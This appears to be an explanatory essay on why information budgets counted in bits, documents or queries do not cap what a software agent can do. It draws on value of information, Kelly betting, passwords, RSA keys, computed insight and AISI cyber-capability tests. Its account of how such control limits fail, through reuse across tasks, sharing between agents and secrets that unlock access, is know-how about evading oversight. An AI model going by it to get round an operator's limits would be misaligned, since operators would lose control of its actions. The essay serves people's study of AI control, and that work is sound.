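# Why counting bits, documents or queries does not measure the capability an agent gains from information

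## What a limit on information is supposed to guarantee

An information budget limits the total information an agent may take in, with each item counting toward the total. Its purpose is to cap what the agent can do. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, but here it is mostly a program that reads files, asks questions and then acts. Some budgets count bits and others count documents or queries, all in the hope that an agent that takes in little should be able to do only so much. Decision theory, economics and computer security are all relevant to that hope, because researchers in each field have had to work out how what people learn relates to what they can then achieve.

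An operator gives a software agent access to a large archive and lets it read up to 1,000 documents and send up to 500 queries. A document is any stored file the agent opens, and it counts once whatever its length. A query is one request to an outside source, such as a search engine, a database, a human expert or another program, together with the answer. The operator must decide whether these two numbers limit what the agent can do.

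The operator needs a way to measure what an agent can do. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a goal. A capability gain is the increase in what an agent can achieve, for a stated goal, from an item of information. If the goal is to repair a pump, and reading the manual raises the agent's chance of success from 20% to 70%, the gain is 50 percentage points. Decision theorists have a standard way to compute such a gain, called the value of information. The operator wants to limit gains of this kind but so far has only a count of files and requests.

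### What each unit counts

Counting documents or queries doesn't measure how much each one provides. A one-line note and a thousand-page manual each count as one document. Likewise, 500 queries count the same whether the answers are short or long. If every answer is yes or no, the answers can form at most 2^500 different patterns, so 500 bits are enough to store them. If every answer is a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits per character, the answers take up 12 million bits.

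So it is tempting to drop documents and queries and measure everything in bits. But people use "bit" for more than one quantity.

The simplest measure is message length, the number of bits a file occupies. At 8 bits per character, a text of 10,000 characters takes up 80,000 bits. Much of that is redundant, because a reader who knows the language could have guessed it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) estimated the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly 50%, counting only structure that spans up to about eight letters. With 26 letters and a space, each character can carry at most about 4.75 bits, so by Shannon's estimate the text holds about 24,000 bits of information. Counting structure over longer distances would lower that number further.

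The other quantities depend on probabilities. Suppose the agent is looking for a contract that is in one of four rooms. Its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before asking anything, is 1/2 for room A, 1/4 for room B, and 1/8 each for rooms C and D. A bit of information, as opposed to a bit of length, is the amount needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Three measures build on this unit.

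The surprise of a single outcome is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the agent gave that outcome. The surprise is 1 bit for finding the contract in room A and 3 bits for finding it in room D.

Entropy is the average surprise over all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits.

This is how uncertain the agent is about the room before it learns anything.

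Mutual information is the average number of bits by which a message reduces uncertainty about an unknown. It equals the entropy of the unknown before the message minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. If the agent asks "Is it in room A?" and the source is reliable, a yes leaves no uncertainty and a no leaves 1.5 bits. The average is 0.75 bits, down from 1.75, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the agent asks "Is it in room D?", the answer will probably be no and will rule out little, so the mutual information is only about 0.54 bits. If it asks about room A but the source gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Each case involves one query and a one-word answer. A source could also expand the same "no" into a sentence hundreds of bits long without telling the agent anything more about the room.

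Mutual information is the best of these measures for the operator's purpose, because it is tied to a particular unknown and allows for unreliable sources. But it does not measure whether the unknown matters to the agent, which may have no use for the contract.

All three measures also ignore the reader's computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Shannon's measures and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string) both assume an observer who can compute without limit. Its clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret key into a long string. Someone with unlimited time could work back from the string to the key, so on the classical account the string contains no more information than the key did. No observer with a realistic amount of time could tell the string from pure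 noise, so the number of bits it holds depends on how much computing the reader can do.

### What Shannon left out on purpose

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information. His problem was to reproduce at one point a message selected at another. He granted that messages often have meaning, but wrote that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." An engineer designing a telephone line doesn't know which messages people will send, so the line has to work for every message they might choose. The design therefore depends on the number of possible messages.

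The logarithm comes from the same practical source. Adding one relay to a bank doubles the number of states the bank can be in, and engineers want to count that as one more unit of storage. Shannon also showed that three conditions determine the entropy formula, up to the choice of unit. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and give a consistent total when someone splits one choice into two successive choices. None of these conditions concerns what the receiver does with the message. Shannon gave this derivation mainly to lend his definitions some plausibility. He thought their real justification lay in the theory that followed from them, which describes how much a channel can carry.

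In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, a commentary on Shannon's theory for a wider readership, Weaver illustrated the point with two possible messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The sender picks one by closing or opening a switch. If the sender is equally free to choose either, the choice involves one bit of information. Weaver added that it is misleading to assign that bit to either message, since the measure applies to the whole situation of choice. This is a problem for the operator, because a document does not have a fixed number of bits, as it does of pages, until somebody specifies what else it might have said and with what probability.

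Economists noticed early that the number of bits in a piece of information does not measure its usefulness. In *Information and Economic Behavior*, Arrow (1973) imagined a large manufacturer who thinks the price of his product is equally likely to rise or fall. Learning which will happen gives him one bit, the same amount he would get from watching a fair coin toss. Arrow concluded that Shannon's measure is not in general appropriate for economic analysis because it does not account for the value of the information, but he allowed that it might be a useful measure of the cost of acquiring it. An information budget is also a list of costs, and the operator hopes that limiting them will limit results.

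### Why the same trick works for fuel

That hope is sound in other areas. Give a driver 50 litres of petrol and a car that covers at most 20 kilometres per litre, and the driver can't travel more than 1,000 kilometres in total, whatever the trips are for. The guarantee holds because petrol burned on one trip can't be used for the next, and because there is a maximum distance the car can travel on each litre. A cap on money works in much the same way, since money spent on one thing can't be spent on another, and prices limit how much it can buy.

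The first fact does not hold for information. Information is non-rival, which means that people can copy and reuse it without depleting it. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast information with a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time, where one person's consumption leaves less for others. Any number of firms can use the same million labelled images at once, and an algorithm that one firm trains on them can run in one car or a million. Jones and Tonetti define information as economic goods that can be written entirely as a string of ones and zeros.

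This has two consequences for the operator. First, a limit on how much an agent reads does not limit how widely it can use what it learns. Arrow observed that the cost of information depends only on the item and not on its use, so a large producer gains more from a given discovery than a small one. Similarly, an agent that reads one document describing a fault in a common type of pump uses one unit of its allowance, whether it then repairs one pump or ten thousand. Second, agents can share what they read. Arrow also pointed out that nobody loses information by passing it on. If ten agents can communicate and each has its own allowance of 1,000 documents, together they can give every agent the contents of 10,000.

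Non-rival information can still lose its value as more people learn it. Arrow described an economy of food gatherers who insure each other against bad weather. A gatherer who secretly buys an accurate forecast can make large gains by betting on the weather, but once enough others have bought it too, the odds shift and the gains disappear, even though the forecast is just as accurate. A budget on one agent's reading does not cause this loss of value, because it does not increase the number of other people who know the information.

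An operator can meter information only when the agent acquires it. After that, the agent can apply an item to any number of tasks. The operator can block certain actions, but this limits action, not information, and would work in the same way if the agent had read nothing. Wiping the agent's memory does remove what it has learned, provided that no copy has gone elsewhere.

An agent can also become more capable by thinking further about what it already has. Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started from the rules of the game and reached superhuman strength by playing, without studying human games. Shannon's information theory and algorithmic information theory both imply that it learned almost nothing, since the rules and the training procedure are short to describe. An operator who recorded only what AlphaZero took in from outside would have recorded very little.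 Computing time, unlike information, is used up as a program runs, so the operator could cap it too, but that would be a separate limit.

### Four requirements

If a limit counts information only when the agent receives it, the amount counted has to cover everything the agent might later do with that information. This is a demanding standard for a single number, so it helps to split it into four requirements.

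The operator must be able to decide how much an item counts against the limit before the agent reads it, because refusing access afterward is pointless. A directory listing shows a file's size before anyone opens it, but not how useful the file is. Economists call a version of this problem Arrow's information paradox, after Arrow (1962), *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no reason to pay. An operator who had already read the whole archive could decide in advance how much each document should count, but that would take a great deal of reading and wouldn't help with queries, whose answers may not exist until the agent asks.

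An information budget is a running total, so the amount counted for two items together must also equal the sum of their separate amounts. Document counts meet this requirement by construction. Entropy meets it only when the items are independent; Shannon proved that the uncertainty of two events together is otherwise less than the sum of their separate uncertainties. But the operator needs the total to track capability, and the capability gained from two items together can be more than the sum of their separate contributions as well as less. Arrow noted that items of information are typically complementary in value, so they have to be pooled for best use.

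The next requirement is that if two collections of items have the same total, the same ceiling should apply to the most an agent could gain from either. Otherwise an operator who knows that an agent has used 1,000 units would still have to inspect the items to learn anything about what it could gain, and the limit was meant to make that inspection unnecessary. Setting the ceiling at the best outcome the agent could reach if it knew everything would meet this requirement for every collection, but it would rule out nothing. The ceiling therefore also has to be low enough to exclude something the operator cares about.

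Finally, the ceiling must be goal-independent, meaning that it holds for every decision problem and not just one the operator picked in advance. A decision problem consists of a set of possible actions, an unknown state of the world, and the payoff of each action in each state. Arrow's manufacturer gains from the price forecast but not from the coin, while the reverse is true for someone who has bet on the coin. An operator who can't tell which of the two the agent resembles needs a limit that covers both.

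In symbols, write c(x) for the charge on item x, C(S) for the sum of the charges on a collection S, and G(S, d) for the capability gain that S brings in decision problem d, with payoffs on some agreed scale. The operator is looking for charges c, fixed in advance, and a single function f such that

G(S, d) ≤ f(C(S)) for every collection S and every decision problem d.

The condition "every decision problem" requires the most knowledge from the operator, but it is not always needed. If the operator knows what the agent is trying to achieve, d is fixed, and they can calculate the gain from an item directly.

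## Working out what information is worth for one known goal

For a known goal the calculation is routine. It compares the best the agent can expect to do with an item of information against the best it can expect to do without it, and the difference is the value of information. The work goes in five steps:

1. Write down the decision problem (actions, states and payoffs) and the agent's prior.
2. For each action, average the payoff over the states, using the prior as weights. The highest of these averages is what the agent can expect with no information.
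3. List the results the information might have and how likely each one is. For each result, work out the new probabilities of the states.
4. For each result, find the action with the highest average payoff under those new probabilities.
5. Average these highest payoffs over the results, and subtract the figure from step 2.

In symbols, with a for the action, s for the state, z for the result and u(a, s) for the payoff:

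V = Σ P(z) · max_a E[u(a, s) | z] − max_a E[u(a, s)], where the sum runs over all results z.

The two terms differ only in when the agent chooses its action. If it chooses after getting the information, it can pick a different action for each result instead of using one action for all of them.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, showed how to calculate the value of information for analysts of business decisions, who often have to judge whether a sample is worth paying for. They defined the value of a result as the increase in payoff when the decision maker learns it and acts differently. If the decision maker would have done the same thing anyway, the value is zero. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, traces formal work on the subject back further, at least to David Blackwell's comparison of experiments, and lists Ronald Howard, who wrote on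 "information value theory" in 1966, among those who developed it later.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also imagined an ideal experiment that reveals the true state. Its expected value is the most that any information about the state could be worth, so spending more than that on sampling is never worthwhile. For one known goal, then, we can find a valid upper limit on the gain without counting bits.

V can't be negative, because an agent that reasons correctly can always ignore what it has learned. An agent that reasons badly can do worse with information than without it. In Xu's example, a driver is considering moving into the left lane, where a truck has started to brake. The braking makes room, but more often than not it also means that a car hidden behind the truck is cutting in. A driver who hasn't noticed the truck stays put, with an expected loss of 0. A driver who notices the braking but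 still assumes the usual low chance of a hidden car changes lanes, and the expected loss rises to 0.02. An operator who wants an upper limit can still use V, because it is the gain of an agent that makes the best use of the item.

### A medical test

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 125, and a test for it comes back positive for 90% of the people who have it and 7% of those who don't. Among 125,000 people, 1,000 are sick. The test is positive for 900 of them and for 8,680 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has a 9.4% chance of being sick, and someone with a negative result has a chance of about 0.09%.

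Before the test, the uncertainty about one person's diagnosis is 0.067 bits, because the person is almost certainly healthy. After the test, it averages 0.044 bits. The difference, about 0.02 bits, is the mutual information between test and diagnosis. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit, more than forty times as much.

Suppose first that someone only wants to guess the diagnosis correctly. Without the test, the best guess is "healthy", which is right 99.2% of the time. The best guess is still "healthy" after a negative result, and also after a positive one, because the chance of disease is then only 9.4%. The test never changes the guess, so it is worth nothing for this goal. Computer security researchers do the same calculation when they ask how much a leak helps somebody guess a secret in one try. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis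 and colleagues) defines the chance of success after a leak by taking the best guess for each possible output and averaging the chances that those guesses are right. Here the chance of success is 99.2% both before and after the test.

Now suppose that treatment costs 1 and always works, while untreated disease costs 100. Treating everyone costs 1 per person. Treating nobody costs 100 × 1/125 = 0.80 per person, so without the test the best policy is to treat nobody. With the test, the best policy is to treat the people who test positive. Treatment then costs an average of 0.077 per person, and untreated disease in the people the test misses adds 0.08. The total is about 0.16, so the test is worth about 0.64 per person.

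All of that value comes from the positive results. Treating a person who tests positive lowers their expected cost from 9.4 to 1, a saving of 8.4, and about 7.7% of people test positive. A negative result saves nothing, because that person would have gone untreated without the test.

A perfect test would let the clinic treat only the sick, at a cost of 0.008 per person, and would be worth 0.79. So the imperfect test provides about a third of a perfect test's bits but about four fifths of its value.

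The test's value of 0.64 also depends on the cost of treatment. If treatment costs 5, the test is worth 0.34. If it costs 10, treatment isn't worthwhile even after a positive result, so the test is worth nothing. If it costs 0.05, it makes sense to treat everyone whatever the result, so the test is again worth nothing. The mutual information is the same in every case, because it depends only on the disease and the test.

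### One bit about a skiing season

In the medical case, a small amount of information is worth more to some people than to others. Sometimes one bit is all the information anyone could use. The standard example is ski rental, a problem from the study of online algorithms, which have to act before seeing all their input. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and doesn't know how many days they will ski.

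This problem has no prior, so computer scientists judge a rule by its worst case, which is the largest possible ratio of the rule's cost to what a skier who knew the number of days would have paid. That skier pays 1 a day for a season shorter than ten days and 10 for a season of ten days or more.

Without information, and without choosing at random, the skier can only fix a day on which to buy. The worst case is that the skiing ends that same day. Buying on day 1 can then cost 10 instead of 1, a ratio of 10. Buying on day 5 can cost 14 instead of 5, a ratio of 2.8, and buying on day 10 can cost 19 instead of 10, a ratio of 1.9. Waiting until day 11 raises the ratio to 2, because the cost can be 20 instead of 10, and later days are worse. The best ratio such a rule can guarantee is therefore 1.9.

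Suppose a reliable source tells the skier, yes or no, whether there will be at least ten days of skiing. If yes, the skier buys at once, and if no, the skier rents throughout. Either way the skier pays the lowest possible cost, and the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1. Learning the exact number of days, in a season of up to 1,000, would take ten bits and save no more money.

This depends on the answer being right. Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, point out that if a false answer leads the skier to rent forever, the cost has no limit. One of their rules limits this risk by having the skier buy on day k after a yes, and on day 10 after a no if the skiing is still going on. With k = 5, the worst ratio is 1.4 when the advice is true and 2.8 when it is false. With k = 1, the two figures are 1 and 10. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no deterministic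 rule can improve on this trade-off, however many bits of advice it gets from a source that might be lying.

The skier can even improve on 1.9 without learning anything about the season, by choosing the buying day at random. *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the formula for the best random rule, and with a price of 10 the ratio comes to about 1.54. (This compares expected costs, and assumes that the length of the season doesn't depend on the skier's random choice.)

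A message with no content can help too, even though an operator who charged by message length would charge nothing for it. In Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026), *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*, the skier gets a signal at a uniformly random moment during the season. The signal's only information is its time of arrival, which is a clue to how long the season will be. In the continuous-time version of the problem, the signal lowers the best deterministic ratio from 2 to about 1.478.

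Adding a prior turns a worst-case ratio into a value of information in the formula's sense. Suppose the season lasts either one day or twenty, with equal probability. The best plan without information is to rent on the first day and buy on the second if there is one, which costs 6 on average. A skier who knows the length in advance pays 1 or 10, an average of 5.5. Knowing the season's length in advance provides exactly one bit, but it is worth only 0.5 because the skier can find out the same thing by waiting a day.

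A large amount of information can be worth nothing. Suppose the skier already knows there will be at least ten days of skiing, and then gets a record of the wind and temperature at the resort for every minute of the season. The file might contain millions of bits, most of them unpredictable, but the skier would buy skis on the first morning with or without it.

### Why bits and value come apart

The reason is geometric. For any fixed action, the expected cost is a linear function of the probability of disease, p. Treating costs 1 whatever p is, and not treating costs 100p. The best available cost at each p is the lower of the two lines, so it has a kink where they cross, at p = 1/100.

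The test moves a person's probability from 0.8% to either 9.4% or 0.09%. The average of the two new probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal 0.8%. If both fall on the same side of the kink, where the line is straight, the lowest expected loss is on average the same after the test as before it, so the test has no value. It therefore has value for the clinic, whose kink at 1% lies between the two new probabilities, but not for the guesser, whose kink at 50% lies above both.

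Entropy is curved everywhere when plotted against the same probability, so any change in the probabilities contributes to the mutual information, whether or not it could affect a decision.

This also suggests that the two measures would agree if the payoff were curved in the same way as entropy. An example is the payoff of a forecaster who announces a probability for each diagnosis and receives a penalty of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability announced for the true diagnosis. Honest probabilities minimize the expected penalty, which then equals the entropy. Xu shows that the value of information under this kind of loss is exactly the mutual information. The medical test lowers the expected penalty from 0.067 to 0.044, so it is worth 0.023 to the forecaster, while it is worth 0.64 to the clinic and nothing to the guesser.

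There is a natural situation in which money behaves like the forecaster's logarithmic payments, though those payments may look contrived to make the numbers work out.

### Kelly's gambler

Shannon had proved that the rate of a noisy channel is the rate at which suitably coded messages can get through with hardly any errors. Engineers had begun to use the same number for systems such as radar, which involve no coding, and Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, thought this was unjustified. One remedy would be to assign a penalty to every combination of symbol sent and symbol received. Kelly found this too general, since the penalties would depend on things outside the communication system. He wanted a realistic situation where the payoff was already defined.

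Kelly considered a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before they become public. The teams are equally matched, and the gambler can still bet at even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler bets everything each time and doubles the money with every game. Kelly measured this growth by its exponential rate G, the long-run average of log₂ of the factor by which the capital grows per bet. Here G = 1, and the wire carries one bit per game.

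Now let the wire be right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. Betting everything still gives the highest expected capital, but a single wrong tip ruins the gambler, and sooner or later one will come. So let the gambler stake a fraction f of the capital each time. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run of bets, the growth rate settles at

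G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f).

The best fraction is f = q − p, and substituting it gives

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q.

This equals the mutual information between the tip and the result. Without the wire, the gambler has no edge and G is zero, so the whole growth rate comes from the wire.

With a tip that is right 90% of the time, the gambler stakes 80% of the capital on each game, and G is 0.53 bits per bet, the same figure as in the earlier case of the contract and the source that was wrong one time in ten. At that rate, the capital grows by about 44% per bet in the long run. After ten bets with nine correct tips, the gambler has almost 40 times the starting sum. A rival who stakes everything on each of the ten tips has a 35% chance of ending with 1,024 times the starting sum, and otherwise ends with nothing.

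The result holds for races with any number of horses, because the gambler's problem is the same as the forecaster's. After a race, the gambler's capital is the old capital times the odds on the winner times the fraction staked on the winner. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The odds contribute the same amount with or without the tip, so only the logarithm of the fraction staked on the winner matters to the comparison. Dividing the capital among the horses therefore amounts to announcing probabilities. The best division matches the true probabilities given the tip, and the gain from the tip is the mutual information.

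Kelly concluded that the gambler can ignore the posted odds. Even if the odds don't match the real chances, the wire adds exactly its mutual information to the growth rate, provided the track keeps none of the money.

### What the match depends on

Kelly used the logarithm because the gambler reinvests, and he said it had nothing to do with how much the gambler valued money. Capital multiplies from bet to bet, so its logarithm is a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Kelly also described a gambler who cannot reinvest because his wife lets him bet at most one dollar a week. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

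A tip's value to the one-dollar gambler is easy to work out. At even money, a tip that is right 90% of the time brings an expected profit of 80 cents a week, and one that is right 60% of the time brings 20 cents. The better tip carries 0.53 bits and the weaker one only 0.03. The gambler earns about $1.50 per bit from the better tip and nearly $7 per bit from the weaker one, so a budget measured in bits would badly undervalue weak tips.

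Someone who does reinvest may still have a different attitude to risk. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) studies a family of payoffs with a single parameter, β, that includes Kelly's criterion (β approaching 0), expected return (β = 1) and the worst-case return (β approaching minus infinity). For the 90% tip at even money, measured on the same logarithmic scale, the gain is 0.53 under Kelly's criterion, 0.85 for the expected-return gambler, who bets everything, 0.32 for a more cautious gambler with β = −1, and zero for one who cares only about the worst case, since the tip might be wrong. The paper shows that other measures of information, named after Alfréd Rényi, replace Shannon's in these cases. So there may be a suitable way to count bits for each attitude to risk, but an operator would have to know the attitude first. *Multivariate Rényi divergences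 characterise betting games with multiple lotteries* (2026) extends this approach to gamblers who face several lotteries at once.

The gambler also has to be able to bet only part of the money. Kelly lists control over the amounts as one of the essential requirements. If the only choice is to bet everything or nothing, the 90% tip still carries 0.53 bits, but they are worth nothing to a gambler who wants long-run growth. That gambler has to turn the tip down, because the first loss would take all the money.

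The growth rate a tip adds also stops matching the information it carries when the track takes a cut. Suppose a winning one-dollar bet returns $1.80 instead of $2. The 90% tip then adds about 0.41 to the growth rate instead of 0.53. A tip that is right 55% of the time still carries a little information but becomes worthless, because a one-dollar bet on it returns 99 cents on average.

When a market doesn't offer a separate bet on each outcome, information can add less to the growth rate than its bit count suggests. Tepedelenlioglu (2021), in *Portfolio Growth Rate and Ergodic Capacity of Fading Channels*, considers an investor who divides money among stocks. The gain in growth rate is at most the mutual information, and the two are equal in horse races. If the market has only cash and one stock that never loses value, the investor puts everything into the stock with or without a forecast.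 Even a perfect forecast of how much the stock will rise therefore adds nothing to the growth rate, however many bits it contains. Tepedelenlioglu gives a second upper limit for such cases, the entropy of which asset will do best. With two assets, that is at most one bit per period, no matter how detailed the forecast. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009) derives a similar upper limit for information that arrives over time, which is also exact for horse races.

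Finally, the gambler must know how reliable the tips are. *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (2022) shows that, at fair odds, the growth rate equals the mutual information minus a penalty for wrong beliefs. If the tip is right 90% of the time but the gambler believes it is right 99% of the time, the gambler bets too much and the growth rate drops from 0.53 to 0.32. At a believed accuracy of 99.9%, the growth rate is almost zero, and a gambler who is any more confident loses money.

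Most of these departures make the information worth less than its bits suggest, and for growing capital it provably can't be worth more. *The fitness value of information* gives the argument for organisms that get a cue about their environment and divide their investment among different body types. A rival that doesn't get the cue can split its resources among all the plans the informed organism might follow, in proportion to how often each cue occurs. Whatever the cue turns out to be, a share of the rival's resources equal to that cue's probability follows the same plan as the informed organism, so the rival falls behind by at most a factor of one over that probability. The average logarithm of this maximum factor is the entropy of the cue, whatever the payoffs are.

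An operator whose agent has only this goal can therefore limit the agent's gains by capping the bits it receives. But the cap limits the logarithm of the agent's wealth, so each additional bit allows another doubling. Forty bits, enough to store a five-letter word at eight bits per character, can turn one dollar into about a trillion if they are reliable yes-or-no tips on even-money bets.

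## Testing a count against a password, an insight and an exploit

Few agents share the goal of Kelly's gambler. An agent that reads an archive might find the password to another system, think of a better way to do a job, or notice a flaw in a program that lets it break in. An information budget is supposed to limit what the agent can do in all three cases.

### A password

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, conjectured that observing n bits about the world gives an agent at most n extra bits of control over it. Roughly, an agent has n bits of control if it can bring about whichever of 2^n outcomes someone names.

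The conjecture holds in simple cases. Suppose a stairwell lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when the switches are in different positions. Somebody sets the far switch by tossing a coin. An agent at the near switch, which can see neither the lamp nor the far switch, has no control, because the lamp will be on half the time whatever the agent does. Observing the far switch's position gives the agent one bit of information and, because it can then turn the lamp on or off at will, one bit of control.

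Counting bits fails when a password guards something large. Suppose a channel can carry a message of a million bits, but the sender has to attach a random 50-bit password, which is about as hard to guess as a random string of eight or nine letters and digits. The receiver gets the message if the password is right and only zeros otherwise. A sender who has to guess will be right about once in a quadrillion (2^50) tries, so the expected throughput is a million divided by 2^50, or about a billionth of a bit. A sender who knows the password gets the whole million bits through, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of control.

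Learning even one bit can greatly increase how much a sender gets through a channel. Suppose each message is a million-bit number, and a coin toss decides whether the channel will deliver only even numbers or only odd ones. A sender who doesn't know the result will lose half the messages and get about 500,000 bits through on average, while a sender who knows it gives up only the last binary digit and gets 999,999 bits through.

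In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, the pseudonymous writer dr s (2023) reports that the answer to Wentworth's question is "arbitrarily many" bits of control for a single bit of observation. The designer of the channel could replace the million-bit message with a billion-bit one and keep the same password. Because a sender can always guess, 50 bits can't multiply the expected throughput by more than 2^50, but that limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

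The bits in a password measure how hard it is to guess, and their number is the same whether the password protects a company's payroll or an empty folder.

Two strings of the same length can also differ in value. *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, by Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider, describes a bank client's record that contains a 10-digit PIN and a 10-digit telephone number. Each takes about 33 bits to store. A thief who learns the PIN can do the client considerable harm, while the telephone number is already public.

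The same paper gives an example of the reverse, in which one fact has two lengths. A house's location takes 129 bits as a postal address, with a five-digit house number, a street name of 20 letters and a five-digit zip code. It takes 69 bits as a pair of GPS coordinates, and either form is enough to find the house.

A more careful count would remove the difference between the addresses. Both totals treat every combination of characters as possible, though hardly any string of 20 letters is a street name and many coordinates are in the sea. In a country with 100 million addresses, 27 bits are enough to pick out one of them in either format. But a more careful count would not separate the PIN from the telephone number. If both are random digits, they still have the same number of bits. Alvim and colleagues conclude that an analyst has to assign a worth to each piece of information separately.

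### Was the power already in the lock?

One could reasonably object that the password itself contributed very little, because the channel already existed and somebody had arranged for 50 bits to control it. Similarly, a thief who steals a rich player's login to an online game can use everything the player owns, but only because the thief knows what the game is and how to play it. If we counted all the rules of the game along with the login, the total might well be larger than the control the thief gains.

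I think this is right about where the power comes from, but it doesn't help the operator. A budget counts only what the agent takes in from now on, so it leaves out what the agent already knows about how computers work and the lock that somebody else has already built.

Another objection is that most of the world isn't built like a lock. If it were, people could get enormous results by saying a few special words, as if by magic. On this view, the guarded channel is an artificial case, and bits of observation might still limit bits of control in the natural world.

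Scientific knowledge makes it hard to accept that a bit count measures capability. Maxwell's equations fit on a few lines, and knowing them lets people build electronics. The Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, needs the right catalyst. If only one of 4,000 candidates works, identifying it takes about 12 bits. Those 12 bits can save a chemist thousands of experiments, and they remain useful for every tonne of ammonia anyone makes afterwards.

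One can object to these examples too. Knowing a law or a catalyst means knowing how the world works, but a chemist also needs to know its present state, such as whether the tank contains the right gases and how pure they are. The more ammonia the chemist makes, the more of these facts somebody has to check. The experiments that led to a law also produced far more bits than the law contains. So perhaps the results are never out of proportion to the observations if we count every observation anyone made along the way.

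An agent can read a scientific law without reading the experiments behind it, though, and a budget would count only the short statement of the law. Locks may be rare in nature, but the operator's agent works among computers, where passwords, access keys and permission settings control almost everything of value and are very common in archives of company files.

### An insight

A password is random, so the agent can't work it out from what it already has. The agent could, in principle, work out some of the most useful things it can learn, though.

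RSA is a widely used encryption system in which each user has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the user, but only the private key can decrypt it. The public key includes a large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key almost immediately.

Deriving a private key from a public key is easy when the numbers are small. Suppose the public key consists of the product 3233 and the exponent 17. Dividing 3233 by each prime in turn, starting from 2, reveals the factor 53 at the sixteenth prime. The other factor is 61, and a short calculation then gives the private exponent, 2753. Real keys use products with hundreds of digits. The same search would still succeed eventually, but Alvim and colleagues point out that a realistic attacker can't expect to derive the private key in any useful time.

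Suppose somebody gives the private key to an agent that already has the public key. Only one private key fits, so its probability was 1 before the agent saw it. By Shannon's measure the agent has gained log₂(1) = 0 bits, but it can now read every message encrypted with the public key.

The value of information, V, as calculated for the medical test and the skier, also gives the wrong answer here. The calculation assumes that an agent already believes everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent would have had the private key from the start, so V is zero. V is therefore a valid upper limit on the gain only for an ideal reasoner. An agent with limited computing power starts out worse off, and it can gain much more than V from being told something that already follows from what it knows.

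We could try to repair the count by pretending that the private key is random and having the agent spread its probabilities over all the candidates it can't yet rule out. For a common key size, the key would then contain about a thousand bits, and we could treat it as a very long password. But these probabilities change as the agent does more computing, so the operator can't find them by looking at the file. The repair also has the same problem as the password, since a thousand bits could protect one unimportant email or a government's entire correspondence.

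Methods have the same property as keys. Suppose a database holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000,000 and answers up to 500 yes-or-no questions about it. An agent that tries one number at a time ("Is it 1?", "Is it 2?") has about a 0.05% chance of finding the number. An agent that first asks whether the number is above 500,000, and then keeps halving the range, always finds it within 20 questions.

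Telling the first agent to halve the range reveals nothing about the secret number, so the mutual information between the advice and the number is zero. Yet the advice raises the agent's chance of success from 0.05% to 100%. The agent might also think of the method on its own, and then there would be no message for the operator to count.

A proof also adds nothing for a reasoner without limits, because the theorem already follows from the axioms. For everyone else, it can replace years of searching with the much easier job of checking each step. Finzi and colleagues note that mathematicians produce new knowledge by reasoning from axioms without outside information. Yet in both classical theories of information, applying a fixed procedure to existing data can't add a meaningful amount of information.

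AlphaZero supplied its own insights in the same way. To explain where the contents of its large trained networks came from, Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. They call their proposed measure of this information epiplexity.

They also give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. The rules don't mention patterns, but running them produces patterns that hold together, travel across the grid and collide in predictable ways. Somebody with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and would have no use for the patterns. An observer who can't do that will predict the grid much better after learning the patterns and how they behave.

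### How much more thinking can add

Tests of language models show how large this effect can be. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave models different token allowances. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the number of tokens a model processes roughly measures how much computing it does on a task.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in one computer security set needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million. With a smaller allowance, the models would have appeared unable to do them. AISI also estimated the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Raising the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this from roughly 2 hours to 14.

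AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, solved five of the six longest problems on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, though it had been given no new documents.

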